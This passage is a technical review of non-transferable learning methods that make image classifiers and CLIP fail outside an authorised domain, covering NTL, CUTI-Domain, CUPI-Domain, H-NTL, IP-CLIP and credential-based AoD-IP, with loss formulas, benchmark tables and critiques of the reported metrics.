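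The experiments used $\alpha = \alpha' = 0.1$ and $\beta = \beta' = 1$. Suppose that $L_S$ is 0.2, $L_A$ is 6 and the discrepancy is 1. The model gives the correct class a probability of about 82% on a typical authorised image and 0.25% on a typical unauthorised one. The distance term is $\min(1,\ 0.1 \times 1) = 0.1$, the product is $0.1 \times 6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$, which is below the cap, and the loss is $0.2 - 0.06 = 0.14$. Raising $L_A$ by 1 would lower the loss by only 0.01, while raising $L_S$ by 1 would increase it by 1, so these settings strongly favour accuracy on the authorised domain.

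The inner cap, like the outer one, is meant to stop a growing distance from dominating the loss. However, it has no effect in the formula as printed. The kernel lies between 0 and 1, so the discrepancy cannot exceed 2 and $\alpha' \cdot \text{MMD}$ cannot exceed 0.2. The cap would matter only with a larger $\alpha'$ or a different kernel.

MMD also ignores classes, since it compares all the authorised features with all the unauthorised ones. It may also fail to clearly separate domains that are already similar, as Zeng and Lu (2022) pointed out in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, which adapted NTL to text. They added a small classifier that learns to identify the domain from the features, which pushes the extractor to keep the domains distinct. Their version dropped $L_A$ and so needed no labels from the unauthorised domain. Compared with ordinary training, the discrepancy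 grew about tenfold, while the error on the authorised domain rose by about 1% on average.

### Results on digits

The main tests of NTL use five collections of images of the digits 0 to 9: handwriting (MNIST), digits scanned from envelopes (USPS), house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN), MNIST digits on varied backgrounds (MNIST-M) and synthetic digits on noisy backgrounds (SYN-D). Wang and colleagues trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on each collection separately and tested it on all five. The table gives averages, in per cent, calculated from their results. Random guessing would score about 10%.

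| Training | Authorised domain | Unauthorised domains | Highest of the 20 unauthorised results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 54.1 | 97.0 |
| NTL, target-specified | 94.1 | 11.0 | 19.1 |
| NTL, target-free | 94.4 | 13.3 | 39.2 |

When examples of the unauthorised domain were available, NTL brought accuracy there close to chance and lowered accuracy on the authorised domain by about one point. The largest fall was from 97.0% to 11.7%, for a network trained on MNIST-M and tested on MNIST. However, even with ordinary training, these networks transferred much less well than CLIP. In half of the 20 pairs, their accuracy on the other domain was already below 50%, so NTL caused only part of the failure.

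### Inventing the unauthorised domain

An owner often can't list every kind of image on which the model should fail, so the target-free version of NTL generates its own unauthorised images from the authorised ones. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise and a class label into an image, and the discriminator tries to distinguish generated images from real ones. In NTL, the discriminator also predicts the image's class. After training, the generator produces images much like those of the authorised domain.

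The next step moves the generated images away from that domain without changing what they show. Wang and colleagues froze the discriminator and trained the generator further, with a loss that penalises images the discriminator assigns to the wrong class and rewards a larger MMD between real and generated features, up to a chosen limit. They used five limits from 0.1 to 0.5. The generator would otherwise move in much the same direction every time, so they also froze increasingly large parts of it to obtain four directions. The images from all these runs form the domain for $L_A$.

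This worked surprisingly well on most pairs. The accuracy of the network trained on MNIST-M fell from 97.0% to 14.7% on MNIST, although the restriction used no real MNIST images. The worst result was for the network trained on SYN-D, whose accuracy on MNIST fell only from 60.4% to 39.2%. Small successive changes to images of digits on cluttered backgrounds may never produce images like clean handwriting. The owner would not know about such a gap, because finding it requires images from the domain the owner did not think of.

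### Drops and the weighted score

Papers in this field report two differences from an ordinarily trained model. Let $A_a^0$ and $A_u^0$ be that model's accuracy on the authorised and the unauthorised domain, and $A_a$ and $A_u$ the restricted model's. The authorised drop $D_a$ and the unauthorised drop $D_u$ are

$$
D_a = A_a^0 - A_a, \qquad D_u = A_u^0 - A_u
$$

in percentage points. A good restriction has a small $D_a$ and a large $D_u$. Some papers also give relative drops, which divide each difference by the original accuracy. For CLIP, Wang and colleagues introduced new measures to balance the two. The weighted score combines them with the accuracy that remains:

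$$
W = A_a \times (D_u - D_a)
$$

where $A_a$ enters as a fraction. Suppose ordinary training gives 80% on the authorised domain and 75% on the unauthorised one, and a restriction changes these to 79% and 10%. The drops are 1 and 65 points, so $W = 0.79 \times (65 - 1) = 50.6$.

Quite different models can get the same score. Accuracies of 75% and 2.6% would also give 50.6, but the customer would lose four more points on the images they paid for. In a ten-class task, the owner would gain little from the drop to 2.6%, since 10% is already no better than guessing.

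$W$ also depends on how well the unrestricted model transferred. If that model had scored only 30% on the unauthorised domain, a restricted model with the same 79% and 10% would get $0.79 \times (20 - 1) = 15.0$, so $W$ scores from different collections are not comparable. Averaging over several unauthorised domains can also hide one on which the model still works, as with SYN-D and MNIST.

Predictions with low accuracy can also still reveal the class. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a method called DSO that trains the model to give a fixed wrong label on unauthorised images, for instance the one after the correct class on the list. If that training succeeded perfectly, $W$ would be excellent, but the predictions would still identify every class.

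A weaker form of this objection applies to NTL. Its loss on an unauthorised image is highest when the correct class gets the lowest probability, and a network that does this reliably must have recognised the object. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether NTL models behave this way, but the full list of probabilities could, because it reveals how often the correct class comes last. Other methods avoid the problem by training the network to give every class equal probability on unauthorised images.

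### Authorised style on unauthorised content

In *Model Barrier*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticised NTL for comparing a limited set of features and ignoring classes in the comparison. They are a different research group, which later developed restrictions for CLIP. Their method, CUTI-Domain (Compact Un-Transferable Isolation Domain), also trains the network to fail on a third, artificial domain between the other two.

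The method relies on an idea from style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of grids called channels, each showing where some pattern occurs. The mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the values in each channel capture much of the style, and the arrangement of high and low values captures the content. Subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\sigma$ removes the style. Multiplying by another image's spread and adding its mean then applies that image's style to the original content.

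CUTI-Domain takes the features $f_u$ of an unauthorised image and the mean and spread of an authorised one, and computes

$$
f_u \times \sigma_a + \mu_a
$$

after a small trained layer has adjusted $\sigma_a$ and $\mu_a$. It repeats this after each of the five blocks of a VGG network. Training alternates between two losses from one pass over the data to the next. Both reward correct answers on authorised images. One rewards wrong answers on the mixed features, the other wrong answers on real unauthorised images. The mixed features look more like the authorised domain than real unauthorised images do, so learning to fail on them should draw a tighter boundary.

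The formula leaves out the step that removes the old style. CUPI-Domain (Compact Un-transferable Pyramid Isolation Domain), which the same group presented in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Say No to Freeloader*, puts it back:

$$
\frac{f_u - \mu_u}{\sigma_u} \times \sigma_a + \mu_a
$$

For example, a channel with the values 2, 2, 6 and 6 has a mean of 4 and a spread of 2. If the authorised image has a mean of 10 and a spread of 3, and we ignore the trained layer, CUTI-Domain produces 16, 16, 28 and 28. These values have a mean of 22 and a spread of 6, which matches neither image. CUPI-Domain produces 7, 7, 13 and 13, which have exactly the authorised mean and spread.

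CUPI-Domain also stores the average style of each class in the authorised domain and adds a loss that pushes the style features of unauthorised images away from these averages. Another loss keeps the class features of unauthorised images close to those of the mixed domain and moves the class features of authorised images away from them.

The two parts of the loss contradict each other more as the mixing improves. Both domains contain the same classes, so an unauthorised alarm clock with a fully authorised style is hard to distinguish from an authorised one. The method needs some difference to remain between real and mixed features, and the extra losses in CUPI-Domain may provide it.

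The next table compares the three methods on four of the digit collections when examples of the unauthorised domain are available. Each accuracy is an average over 12 pairs, calculated from the papers' results.

| Method | Unauthorised accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Unauthorised accuracy, restricted (%) | Unauthorised drop | Authorised drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 58.4 | 11.9 | 46.5 | 1.30 |
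| CUTI-Domain | 64.0 | 8.1 | 55.9 | 0.13 |
| CUPI-Domain | 64.0 | 7.2 | 56.8 | 0.02 |

The gap of more than 9 points between the unauthorised drops of CUTI-Domain and NTL overstates CUTI-Domain's improvement. Wang and colleagues took NTL's drop from the NTL paper, where the ordinary networks transferred less well than theirs. More than half of the gap comes from CUTI-Domain's higher starting accuracy, and the rest comes from pushing accuracy further below chance. For the target-free version, Wang and colleagues ran NTL's code themselves and got unauthorised drops of 53.5 points for CUTI-Domain and 51.2 for NTL.

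It is also doubtful how much the artificial domain contributes. Wang and colleagues compared the full method with three variants on three tasks. One variant used only real unauthorised images, so its loss was the simple subtraction $L_S - L_A$. The full method did best on every task, but its lead was slight on the more complex collections. CUTI-Domain's smaller loss of accuracy on authorised images may be a better argument for it than its larger drop on unauthorised ones.

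### Separating style from content

A classifier trained to fail on an unauthorised domain can learn to rely on image backgrounds, which also causes errors on the authorised domain. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*, give the example of a wildlife park that wants a classifier for camels and sheep to fail on photographs from a zoo. In the park, camels stand in the desert and sheep on grass. Training that only makes the two domains statistically different may teach the network to recognise sand and grass. The network would then fail at the zoo as intended, but would also mistake a sheep on sand for a camel in the park.

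Their method, H-NTL, first learns to separate what an image shows from how it looks. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. H-NTL's version has two encoders, which produce a content vector $c(x)$ and a style vector $s(x)$. It is trained so that a classifier $g$ can predict the class from the content vector, another classifier can predict the domain from the style vector, and the image can be rebuilt from the two vectors together.

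In a second stage, these networks stay fixed and act as teachers for the model $f$ that the owner will release. On an authorised image $x_a$, the model learns to give the scores that $g$ computes from the content. On an unauthorised image $x_u$, it learns the scores that $g$ computes from the style:

$$
L = \lVert f(x_a) - g(c(x_a)) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert f(x_u) - g(s(x_u)) \rVert^2
$$

The constant $\lambda$ balances the two parts. Neither part rewards an ever larger error, so no cap is necessary. Style should carry little information about class, so the model's answers on unauthorised images should be close to uninformative. That is nearer to the independence an owner wants than rewarding wrong answers would be. But this depends on a clean separation, and nothing in the training prevents the style vector from containing information about the class.

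Hong and colleagues compared H-NTL with NTL on several pairs of domains, including Office-Home's product pictures (authorised) and clipart (unauthorised), at 64 × 64 pixels. Random guessing would give 1.5% accuracy.

| Training | Product (%) | Clipart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 31.6 |
| NTL, target-specified | 74.1 | 22.3 |
| H-NTL, target-specified | 76.4 | 6.7 |
| NTL, target-free | 71.2 | 27.0 |
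| H-NTL, target-free | 71.6 | 16.0 |

H-NTL was clearly better here, but its clipart accuracy was still over four times chance. Both halves of the loss were necessary. Without the style half, clipart accuracy rose to 39.1%, higher than with ordinary training. Without the content half, accuracy on product pictures fell to 1.9%.

The target-free version of H-NTL uses blurred, sharpened or otherwise altered copies of the authorised images as the unauthorised domain, so it needs no GAN. This was not enough to prevent transfer on photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. For a network trained on CIFAR10 and tested on STL10, two collections with ten classes, H-NTL lowered the unauthorised accuracy only from 61.6% to 52.7%, and NTL's target-free version raised it slightly, to 63.5%.

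### The methods under one protocol

The 2025 survey also includes NTLBench, which runs five methods with the same network and data. Hong and colleagues used VGG-13 and 64 × 64 pixel images, paired each domain with the next one in its collection, and tuned every method on separate validation images. The table shows the results for four of the methods on five of the nine collections, before any further training. Each cell gives authorised and then unauthorised accuracy, in per cent. VisDA has computer-generated and real images of 12 classes of objects. DomainNet, the full version of Mini-DomainNet, has six domains and 345 classes.

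| Collection | Ordinary training | NTL | CUTI-Domain | CUPI-Domain | H-NTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7 / 56.0 | 95.6 / 12.2 | 97.0 / 9.5 | 96.7 / 8.8 | 97.5 / 9.6 |
| CIFAR10 and STL10 | 88.2 / 65.7 | 83.9 / 9.9 | 85.1 / 10.7 | 86.0 / 11.3 | 87.2 / 9.9 |
| VisDA | 86.8 / 37.7 | 82.0 / 10.9 | 85.3 / 8.9 | 84.6 / 8.2 | 86.5 / 8.6 |
| Office-Home | 66.4 / 36.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 11.6 / 2.3 | 51.1 / 17.0 |
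| DomainNet | 45.6 / 9.9 | 7.6 / 1.4 | 14.0 / 2.0 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 33.3 / 2.1 |

The fifth method, SOPHON, which aims mainly to withstand further training, did worse on CIFAR10 and STL10, with 69.5% and 24.8%.

All four methods in the table work roughly as promised on datasets with 10 or 12 classes, but none does on Office-Home, which has 65. There, NTL keeps the authorised accuracy but barely restricts the model. CUTI-Domain and H-NTL halve accuracy on the unauthorised domain but also lower it by 10 to 15 points on the authorised one, and CUPI-Domain ruins accuracy on both. H-NTL's result is much weaker than in its paper, perhaps because clipart and product pictures differ more than most pairs of domains in the benchmark.

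On DomainNet, every method loses more accuracy on the authorised domain than on the unauthorised one, where ordinary training reached only 9.9%. This makes the weighted score misleading. H-NTL, which still classifies a third of the authorised images correctly, gets $0.333 \times (7.8 - 12.3) = -1.5$. CUPI-Domain, which is useless on both domains, gets $-0.3$, the best of the four, because its negative difference is multiplied by a very low authorised accuracy. NTLBench's own overall score is the average of authorised accuracy and unauthorised error. On DomainNet, H-NTL has the highest such score of the four, about 66, but the unrestricted network scores about 68.

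NTL's class-blind MMD, which Wang and colleagues blame for its poor results on complex data, can't be the only cause, because CUTI-Domain and CUPI-Domain don't use it and also fail. The benchmark's small images and older network, VGG, probably contribute. In Wang and colleagues' own tests with Swin, a newer transformer network, CUPI-Domain removed 83% of the unauthorised accuracy on Office-Home and 76% on DomainNet. NTL still did badly on DomainNet with Swin, losing 16 points on the authorised domain, so its weakness does not depend on VGG.

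These results only partly predict what would happen with CLIP. An ordinary network in NTLBench scores 36.9% on Office-Home's unauthorised domains, whereas an adapted CLIP averages 82.7% on domains it was not adapted to, so training would have to remove far more of CLIP's ability. But a stronger network may separate styles more easily. On VisDA, CUTI-Domain reached lower unauthorised accuracy with Swin and Xception than with three older networks.

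Most of these methods also train the whole network, which Wang and colleagues consider particularly demanding for vision-language models. Their objection applies more to very large models than to the CLIP versions in these experiments, since fully fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on a few thousand images takes about 20 minutes.

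## Prompts that make CLIP fail outside an authorised domain

IP-CLIP (Wang et al., 2025) restricts CLIP without changing the weights of either encoder. It trains a small network that produces a text prompt for each image. The prompt should lead CLIP to the right class if the image has the authorised style, and to a wrong class otherwise.

CoOp could not easily do this, because it compares images of every style with the same class vectors. In IP-CLIP the class vectors depend on the image, so training can rearrange the vectors for drawings and barely change those for photographs.

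### Building a prompt from an image

The image encoder processes a picture in a series of layers. IP-CLIP takes the features from several of these layers and computes their means and spreads, which serve as a summary of style, much as in CUTI-Domain. A trained network called the IP Projector converts these statistics into one vector $T$, the domain token. It also converts the features themselves into a few more vectors, $V_1$ to $V_L$, the image tokens, which should describe what the picture shows. The text encoder $g$ receives all of them in front of the class name $e_c$, where CoOp would put its trained context:

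$$
t_c(x) = g\big(T(x), V_1(x), \ldots, V_L(x), e_c\big)
$$

Ideally, a photograph and a drawing of the same alarm clock get similar image tokens and different domain tokens. But the features contain style as well as content, and no part of the loss removes the style. The class vectors can therefore depend on style through the image tokens as well as the domain token, although Wang and colleagues describe the image tokens as independent of the domain. This doesn't harm the owner, but it makes the domain token's contribution hard to judge.

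The paper calls the means and spreads "batch-wise" statistics. If this means the model computes them over a whole batch of images, its answer for one drawing could depend on the other images in the batch. Tests on batches from a single domain might then give better results than an owner would get with a mixed stream of images.

Computing the prompt from the image also makes the model slow, as in CoCoOp, because the text encoder has to process every class name again for each image. The owner has to give the customer the projector and both encoders, because there is no fixed list of class vectors to hand over.

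### Feature banks and mixed features

Before training, unadapted CLIP classifies the training images from both the authorised and unauthorised domains. For each class in each domain, IP-CLIP averages the vectors of the five images with the most confident predictions. For Office-Home, which has 65 classes, this gives a bank of 65 averages per domain. The banks stay fixed during training. Wang and colleagues' earlier CUPI-Domain uses similar class averages but updates them throughout training.

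In the unauthorised domain, each image is assigned to the class that CLIP predicts. A drawing of a lamp that CLIP confidently mistakes for a candle would therefore be included in the average for candles. Such errors are probably rare with everyday objects, but they could be a serious problem with images that CLIP recognises poorly.

An attention module, called STAM (style augment module), uses the banks to create additional training examples. For an image with vector $v$, it computes

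$$
s = \text{Conv}\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V\right) + v
$$

Trained layers compute the query $Q$ from the image, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from a bank of class averages. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well the image matches each class average. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. With three classes and scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The module averages the values using these weights, passes the result through a small convolution and adds the original vector back.

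The authorised bank yields a mixed vector $s_a$, and the unauthorised bank yields $s_u$. Training the model to classify $s_a$ correctly and $s_u$ wrongly should make it depend less on the peculiarities of individual training images. (The paper defines $s_u$ inconsistently. In the text, the query comes from the authorised image, but the formula adds the unauthorised image's vector.) After training, the owner can discard the banks and the attention module.

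### The loss

Training uses pairs of images, one from each domain, and lowers the sum

$$
L = L_a - L_u + L_{ai} - L_{ui} - L_{kl} - \lambda_1 L_m + \lambda_2 L_{en}
$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are constants. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on an authorised image with vector $v_a$ and correct class $y$:

$$
L_a = -\log\frac{e^{v_a\cdot t_y/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_a\cdot t_k/\tau}}
$$

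Wang and colleagues print this formula without the negative logarithm, which leaves only the probability of the correct class. Training the model to lower that probability would make it fail on authorised images, which is the opposite of the aim, so the omission must be a misprint.

The table explains all seven terms. Training raises a term with a minus sign and lowers one with a plus sign.

| Term | Sign | Purpose |
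|---|---|---|
| $L_a$ | + | Correct answers on authorised images |
| $L_u$ | − | Wrong answers on unauthorised images |
| $L_{ai}$ | + | Correct answers on the mixed vectors $s_a$ |
| $L_{ui}$ | − | Wrong answers on the mixed vectors $s_u$ |
| $L_{kl}$ | − | Different class vectors for the two domains, measured by the KL divergence |
| $L_m$ | − | Different domain tokens, measured by the mean squared difference |
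| $L_{en}$ | + | Low entropy on unauthorised images, meaning scores that concentrate on few classes |

Unlike NTL, IP-CLIP does not cap the terms it subtracts. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with 65 classes and a temperature of 0.01, $L_u$ cannot exceed about 204. By comparison, $L_a$ is only 0.08 when the model assigns a probability of 92% to the correct class of an authorised image. The subtracted terms could therefore dominate the loss, but the reported accuracies on authorised images hardly fall, so the imbalance evidently did no harm in these experiments. A low learning rate may have helped.

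IP-CLIP's entropy term trains for low entropy on unauthorised images, which together with $L_u$ encourages confident wrong answers. It is the oddest of the seven terms, because training for equal probabilities, the highest possible entropy, would be an obvious way to make the predictions independent of the true class. The paper's examples include bottles and desk lamps, and the wrong labels include "push pin", "refrigerator" and "screwdriver", so the model does not give every unauthorised image the same label. But a consistent pattern of mistakes would still reveal the class, and Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, which cannot rule this out.

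### Two images through the model

Suppose an owner has authorised Office-Home's product pictures and trained the model to fail on clipart. A customer submits a product picture of an alarm clock. The frozen image encoder computes its vector $v$, as unadapted CLIP would, and the projector computes the domain token and the image tokens from the encoder's layers. The text encoder combines these tokens with each of the 65 class names. To use invented numbers, the resulting similarity to $v$ might be 0.29 for "alarm clock", 0.23 for "desk lamp" and less for everything else. The model predicts "alarm clock" with a probability of over 99%.

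The customer then submits a clipart alarm clock. Its vector $v$ is again the same as unadapted CLIP's. With a hand-written template, $v$ might have a similarity of 0.27 with "alarm clock" and 0.22 with "desk lamp". But the drawing's means and spreads produce a different domain token, so the text encoder produces different class vectors. The similarity might now be 0.14 with "alarm clock" and 0.25 with "screwdriver", so the model confidently answers "screwdriver".

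At no point does the model explicitly decide whether an image is authorised, and the user does not have to state the domain.

### Results with examples of the unauthorised domain

The next table gives the percentage accuracy in the target-specified tests on Office-31, first for an unrestricted adapted CLIP and then for IP-CLIP.

| Authorised domain | Amazon | DSLR | Webcam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 79.4 → 79.4 | 87.5 → 7.5 | 88.8 → 8.8 |
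| DSLR | 83.8 → 3.8 | 95.7 → 95.7 | 98.8 → 6.3 |
| Webcam | 80.0 → 3.8 | 92.5 → 2.5 | 94.4 → 94.4 |

The restriction lowers accuracy on the unauthorised domain by an average of 83 points without reducing accuracy on the authorised domain. It works even between DSLR and Webcam, whose pictures differ mainly in camera quality, and differences in sharpness and colour may be easy to detect from means and spreads. However, each test has only about 80 images, so an accuracy of 7.5% means six correct answers, and a loss of a point or two on the authorised domain could easily go undetected.

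The mean weighted score $W$, which multiplies the authorised accuracy by the difference between the two drops, is 74.84 on Office-31, 55.10 on Office-Home and 54.68 on Mini-DomainNet. Authorised accuracy also barely falls on the two larger collections, by 0.2 points on Office-Home and less than half a point on Mini-DomainNet. But the restricted models still classify 17.7% of unauthorised images correctly on both, about 12 times the rate of random guessing on Office-Home and 22 times on Mini-DomainNet, so their predictions still contain information about the class. The worst result is for the model authorised for Art, which still classifies 34.5% of Real-World photographs correctly, down from 88.5%.

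Wang and colleagues describe tests that each pair one authorised domain with one unauthorised domain. An owner who wants a model to work only on product pictures would have to train it against several domains at once, which is harder. The paper also gives no results for a model trained to fail on clipart and then tested on another style, such as paintings. That experiment would show whether real examples of one unauthorised style help to block another.

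### NTL and CUTI-Domain on CLIP

Wang and colleagues compared IP-CLIP with the original convolutional versions of NTL and CUTI-Domain, and with their own CLIP adaptations of both. The table shows each method's mean $W$ for each collection, followed by the highest accuracy that any of its models kept on an unauthorised domain.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | Mini-DomainNet | Highest unauthorised accuracy (%) |
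|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL, convolutional | 62.11 | 33.75 | 25.95 | 68.0 |
| CUTI-Domain, convolutional | 70.09 | 39.73 | 27.97 | 36.8 |
| NTL, CLIP | 54.98 | 32.76 | 41.59 | 91.3 |
| CUTI-Domain, CLIP | 72.48 | 50.29 | 50.75 | 48.0 |
| IP-CLIP | 74.84 | 55.10 | 54.68 | 34.5 |

NTL does not reliably stop CLIP from working on unauthorised domains. A model authorised for webcam photographs fell from 80.0% to 3.8% on Amazon pictures, but only from 92.5% to 91.3% on DSLR photographs. Another, authorised for Art, stayed at 88.5% on Real-World images. These failures are consistent with Zeng and Lu's objection that NTL's distance measure may not separate domains that are already similar. An owner who tested such a model on only one unauthorised domain could easily misjudge how well the restriction works.

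CUTI-Domain on CLIP comes much closer to IP-CLIP. IP-CLIP left lower accuracy on the unauthorised domain in 24 of the 30 domain pairs, CUTI-Domain did in four, and they tied in two. IP-CLIP's advantage is fairly consistent but small. It reduced unauthorised accuracy by about four points more than CUTI-Domain on Office-Home, about two more on Mini-DomainNet and only 0.2 more on Office-31. Its higher $W$ on Office-31 comes mostly from the authorised domain, where CUTI-Domain lost 1.3 points of accuracy.

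Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP-based restrictions consistently protect better than those based on convolutional networks, but in the table NTL's convolutional version scored higher on both Office collections. CUTI-Domain's higher $W$ with CLIP partly reflects CLIP's higher starting accuracy on unauthorised domains, which leaves more for a restriction to remove. The convolutional CUTI-Domain left less accuracy on unauthorised domains than IP-CLIP did, with 13.1% against 17.7% on Office-Home and 12.6% against 17.7% on Mini-DomainNet. CLIP is the better choice for an owner who needs high accuracy on authorised images, but these results do not show that it is easier to restrict.

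### Results without examples of the unauthorised domain

The target-free version of IP-CLIP makes altered copies of the authorised images, treats the copies as the unauthorised domain and trains as before. It draws the alterations at random from a list of 14. Eight change colours, tones or sharpness, for instance by raising the contrast or reducing the number of colours. Five rotate, shear or shift the image, and one leaves it unchanged.

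The results are much weaker. The table gives the average accuracy on unauthorised domains, in per cent, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results for each pair.

| Collection | Unrestricted | Target-specified | Target-free | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 88.6 | 5.5 | 27.3 | 3.2 |
| Office-Home | 82.7 | 17.7 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 83.2 | 17.7 | 73.7 | 0.8 |

The mean $W$ is 53.46 on Office-31, 15.95 on Office-Home and 5.36 on Mini-DomainNet. On Mini-DomainNet, accuracy on unauthorised domains falls by only 9.48 points, and 11 of the 12 results on those domains are still above 65%. Accuracy on the authorised domain also falls by about three points. When the model is authorised for paintings, the restriction reduces accuracy more on paintings (2.7 points) than on real photographs (1.3 points), which are unauthorised.

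The altered images probably fail to stand in for real unauthorised domains because they don't differ from the authorised images in the way those domains do. Changing the brightness or contrast directly changes the means and spreads in the encoder's early layers, so the projector can learn to detect such changes without learning to recognise a different style. Rotating or shifting a photograph doesn't change its style. A painting has brushstrokes and a sketch has outlines without texture, and none of the 14 alterations produces either. The projector therefore has no training on anything similar to a real sketch, and the results suggest that it often produces a prompt close to the authorised one when given a sketch.

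This explanation fits the better results on Office-31, where the domains differ more in lighting, background and camera quality. It may also explain why the method works better when photographs are the authorised domain. On Mini-DomainNet, a model authorised for real photographs lost 23 points of accuracy on sketches, while one authorised for sketches lost only 10 on real photographs. Reducing the colours in a photograph makes it slightly more like a drawing, but changing the contrast of a drawing can't make it a photograph. It is harder to explain why the model authorised for webcam photographs fell from 92.5% to 10.0% on DSLR photographs, while the one authorised for DSLR photographs fell only from 98.8% to 64.3% on webcam photographs.

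The alterations may also cause errors on the authorised domain. A customer's own product picture might be darker than the training images or slightly tilted, and the model has learned to answer wrongly on pictures altered in these ways. Wang and colleagues tested only ordinary images from each authorised domain, so they would not have detected these errors.

IP-CLIP still did better than the other methods. The better of the CLIP versions of NTL and CUTI-Domain scored 31.80 on Office-31, 6.68 on Office-Home and 2.40 on Mini-DomainNet. The original methods generate their unauthorised images with a GAN. If the CLIP versions did too, the comparison doesn't show how much of IP-CLIP's lead comes from its prompts and how much from its altered images. Either way, a three-point lead is of little use to an owner when the other methods barely work.

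Wang and colleagues later developed *Authorize-on-Demand*, a method for switching domains with credentials. In their slides for it, they say that current defences fail on any new domain and then need complete retraining. They were promoting a replacement, but the claim about failing on new domains is fair for target-free IP-CLIP on the two larger collections.

### Which parts of IP-CLIP matter

In the supplement to their paper, Wang and colleagues add the parts of IP-CLIP step by step in one experiment on Mini-DomainNet, using examples of the unauthorised domain.

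| Version | $W$ | Unauthorised drop | Authorised drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses on both domains and entropy term only | 23.96 | 30.81 | 2.35 |
| With projector, $L_{kl}$ and $L_m$ | 53.60 | 65.41 | 0.41 |
| With feature banks and mixed vectors as well | 54.68 | 65.48 | 0.33 |

Rewarding wrong answers on unauthorised images is not enough alone. Adding the projector and the two terms that separate the domains more than doubles the drop in accuracy on unauthorised images and reduces the harm to the authorised domain. This supports the idea that the class vectors must depend on style. Since Wang and colleagues added all three components together, the experiment does not show how much the projector helps without the separating terms, or whether the image tokens are necessary.

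The feature banks and the attention module seem to add almost nothing. They change the two drops by less than a tenth of a point each, which would account for only about 0.2 of the 1.1 points gained in $W$. The rest may come from averaging over domains or from rounding. An owner could probably leave both out when examples of the unauthorised domain are available. They might matter more in the target-free setting, where training images are less representative, but the supplement has no comparison for that setting.

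The restriction is entirely in the projector, so a customer might try to bypass it. Replacing the projector's output with a hand-written template gives the customer ordinary CLIP, without the owner's adaptation. A more promising attack would be to run one authorised picture through the model, save the resulting 65 class vectors, and compare clipart with those. The image encoder is frozen, so the clipart's own vectors are intact. The saved class vectors might favour the class of the picture that produced them, but averaging the vectors from several authorised pictures could reduce this bias. If the averaged vectors classified clipart as well as CoOp's do, the customer would have removed the restriction without any training or labels.

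Wang and colleagues did not test this attack. Their supplement gives results for every pair of domains and for images with added patches, but it includes no attempt to bypass the restriction or train a restricted model further.

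## Credentials that switch the authorised domain

An owner who trains IP-CLIP for product pictures and later sells a licence for photographs has to train a second model. NTL, CUTI-Domain and their successors have the same limitation, because training fixes the authorised domain. These methods also give no warning, so a customer who submits the wrong kind of image by mistake gets a confident wrong label. AoD-IP, which Wang and colleagues present in *Authorize-on-Demand*, addresses both problems. The owner issues a credential for each domain, and the model can output "unauthorised".

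Zeng and Lu had already added a secret key to their restricted text classifiers in 2022, so that a service could let members use the model on more kinds of text than ordinary users without needing a second model. The key is either an ungrammatical English sentence placed before the input or a trained module of 99,000 parameters that alters the input's word vectors. On a task with three possible answers, accuracy on the blocked genres averaged 36% without a key, 70% with the sentence and 74% with the module, compared with 75% for unrestricted models. These keys allow use on a domain that the owner chose before training. AoD-IP has the more ambitious aim of letting the owner issue a credential for a domain that comes up later.

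### How AoD-IP builds its prompt

Like IP-CLIP, AoD-IP keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and computes image tokens $G(x)$, for what a picture shows, and domain tokens $D(x)$, for its style. Two small networks, the image projector and the domain projector, produce them. The new part is a credential token $c$, which AoD-IP puts in front:

$$
T(x) = [\,c,\ G(x),\ D(x)\,]
$$

A third network, the encryption projector, generates the credentials for a domain from the image encoder's vectors for pictures of that domain. Despite its name, it is an ordinary trained network, not a cryptographic method. The owner keeps it and gives the customer the encoders, the other two projectors and a credential. To authorise another domain, the owner needs some images from it to generate a new credential. Wang and colleagues do not specify how many images they use to generate each one.

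Training uses authorised images, real images from one unauthorised domain and an "extended domain" of copies of the authorised images with random style changes. All three groups get the authorised credential, but the model should refuse the last two. The altered copies stand in for domains the owner hasn't thought of. Wang and colleagues chose subtle changes because they considered small differences the hardest to detect. This reasoning is doubtful, because the target-free version of IP-CLIP also trained on altered copies and still classified 74% of unauthorised images correctly on Mini-DomainNet.

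### The unauthorised class and the loss

For a task with $N$ classes, the model outputs $N+1$ scores, the last for an extra "unauthorised" class, $U$. If $U$ has the highest score, the model rejects the image. Otherwise it reports that the image is authorised and names its class.

Write $\ell(p,k) = -\log p(k)$ for the cross-entropy when the desired answer is $k$. The loss is then

$$
L = \lambda\,\big[\ell(p_a, y) - \ell(p_a, U)\big] + \ell(p_u, U) + \ell(p_e, U) - \text{KL}(f_a \,\|\, f_e)
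$$

where $p_a$, $p_u$ and $p_e$ are the predictions for an authorised, an unauthorised and an extended image, $y$ is the correct class and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The bracket rewards the correct class and penalises refusal on authorised images. The next two terms reward refusal on the other images. The last term pushes apart the text vectors $f_a$ and $f_e$ that the model computes for authorised and extended images.

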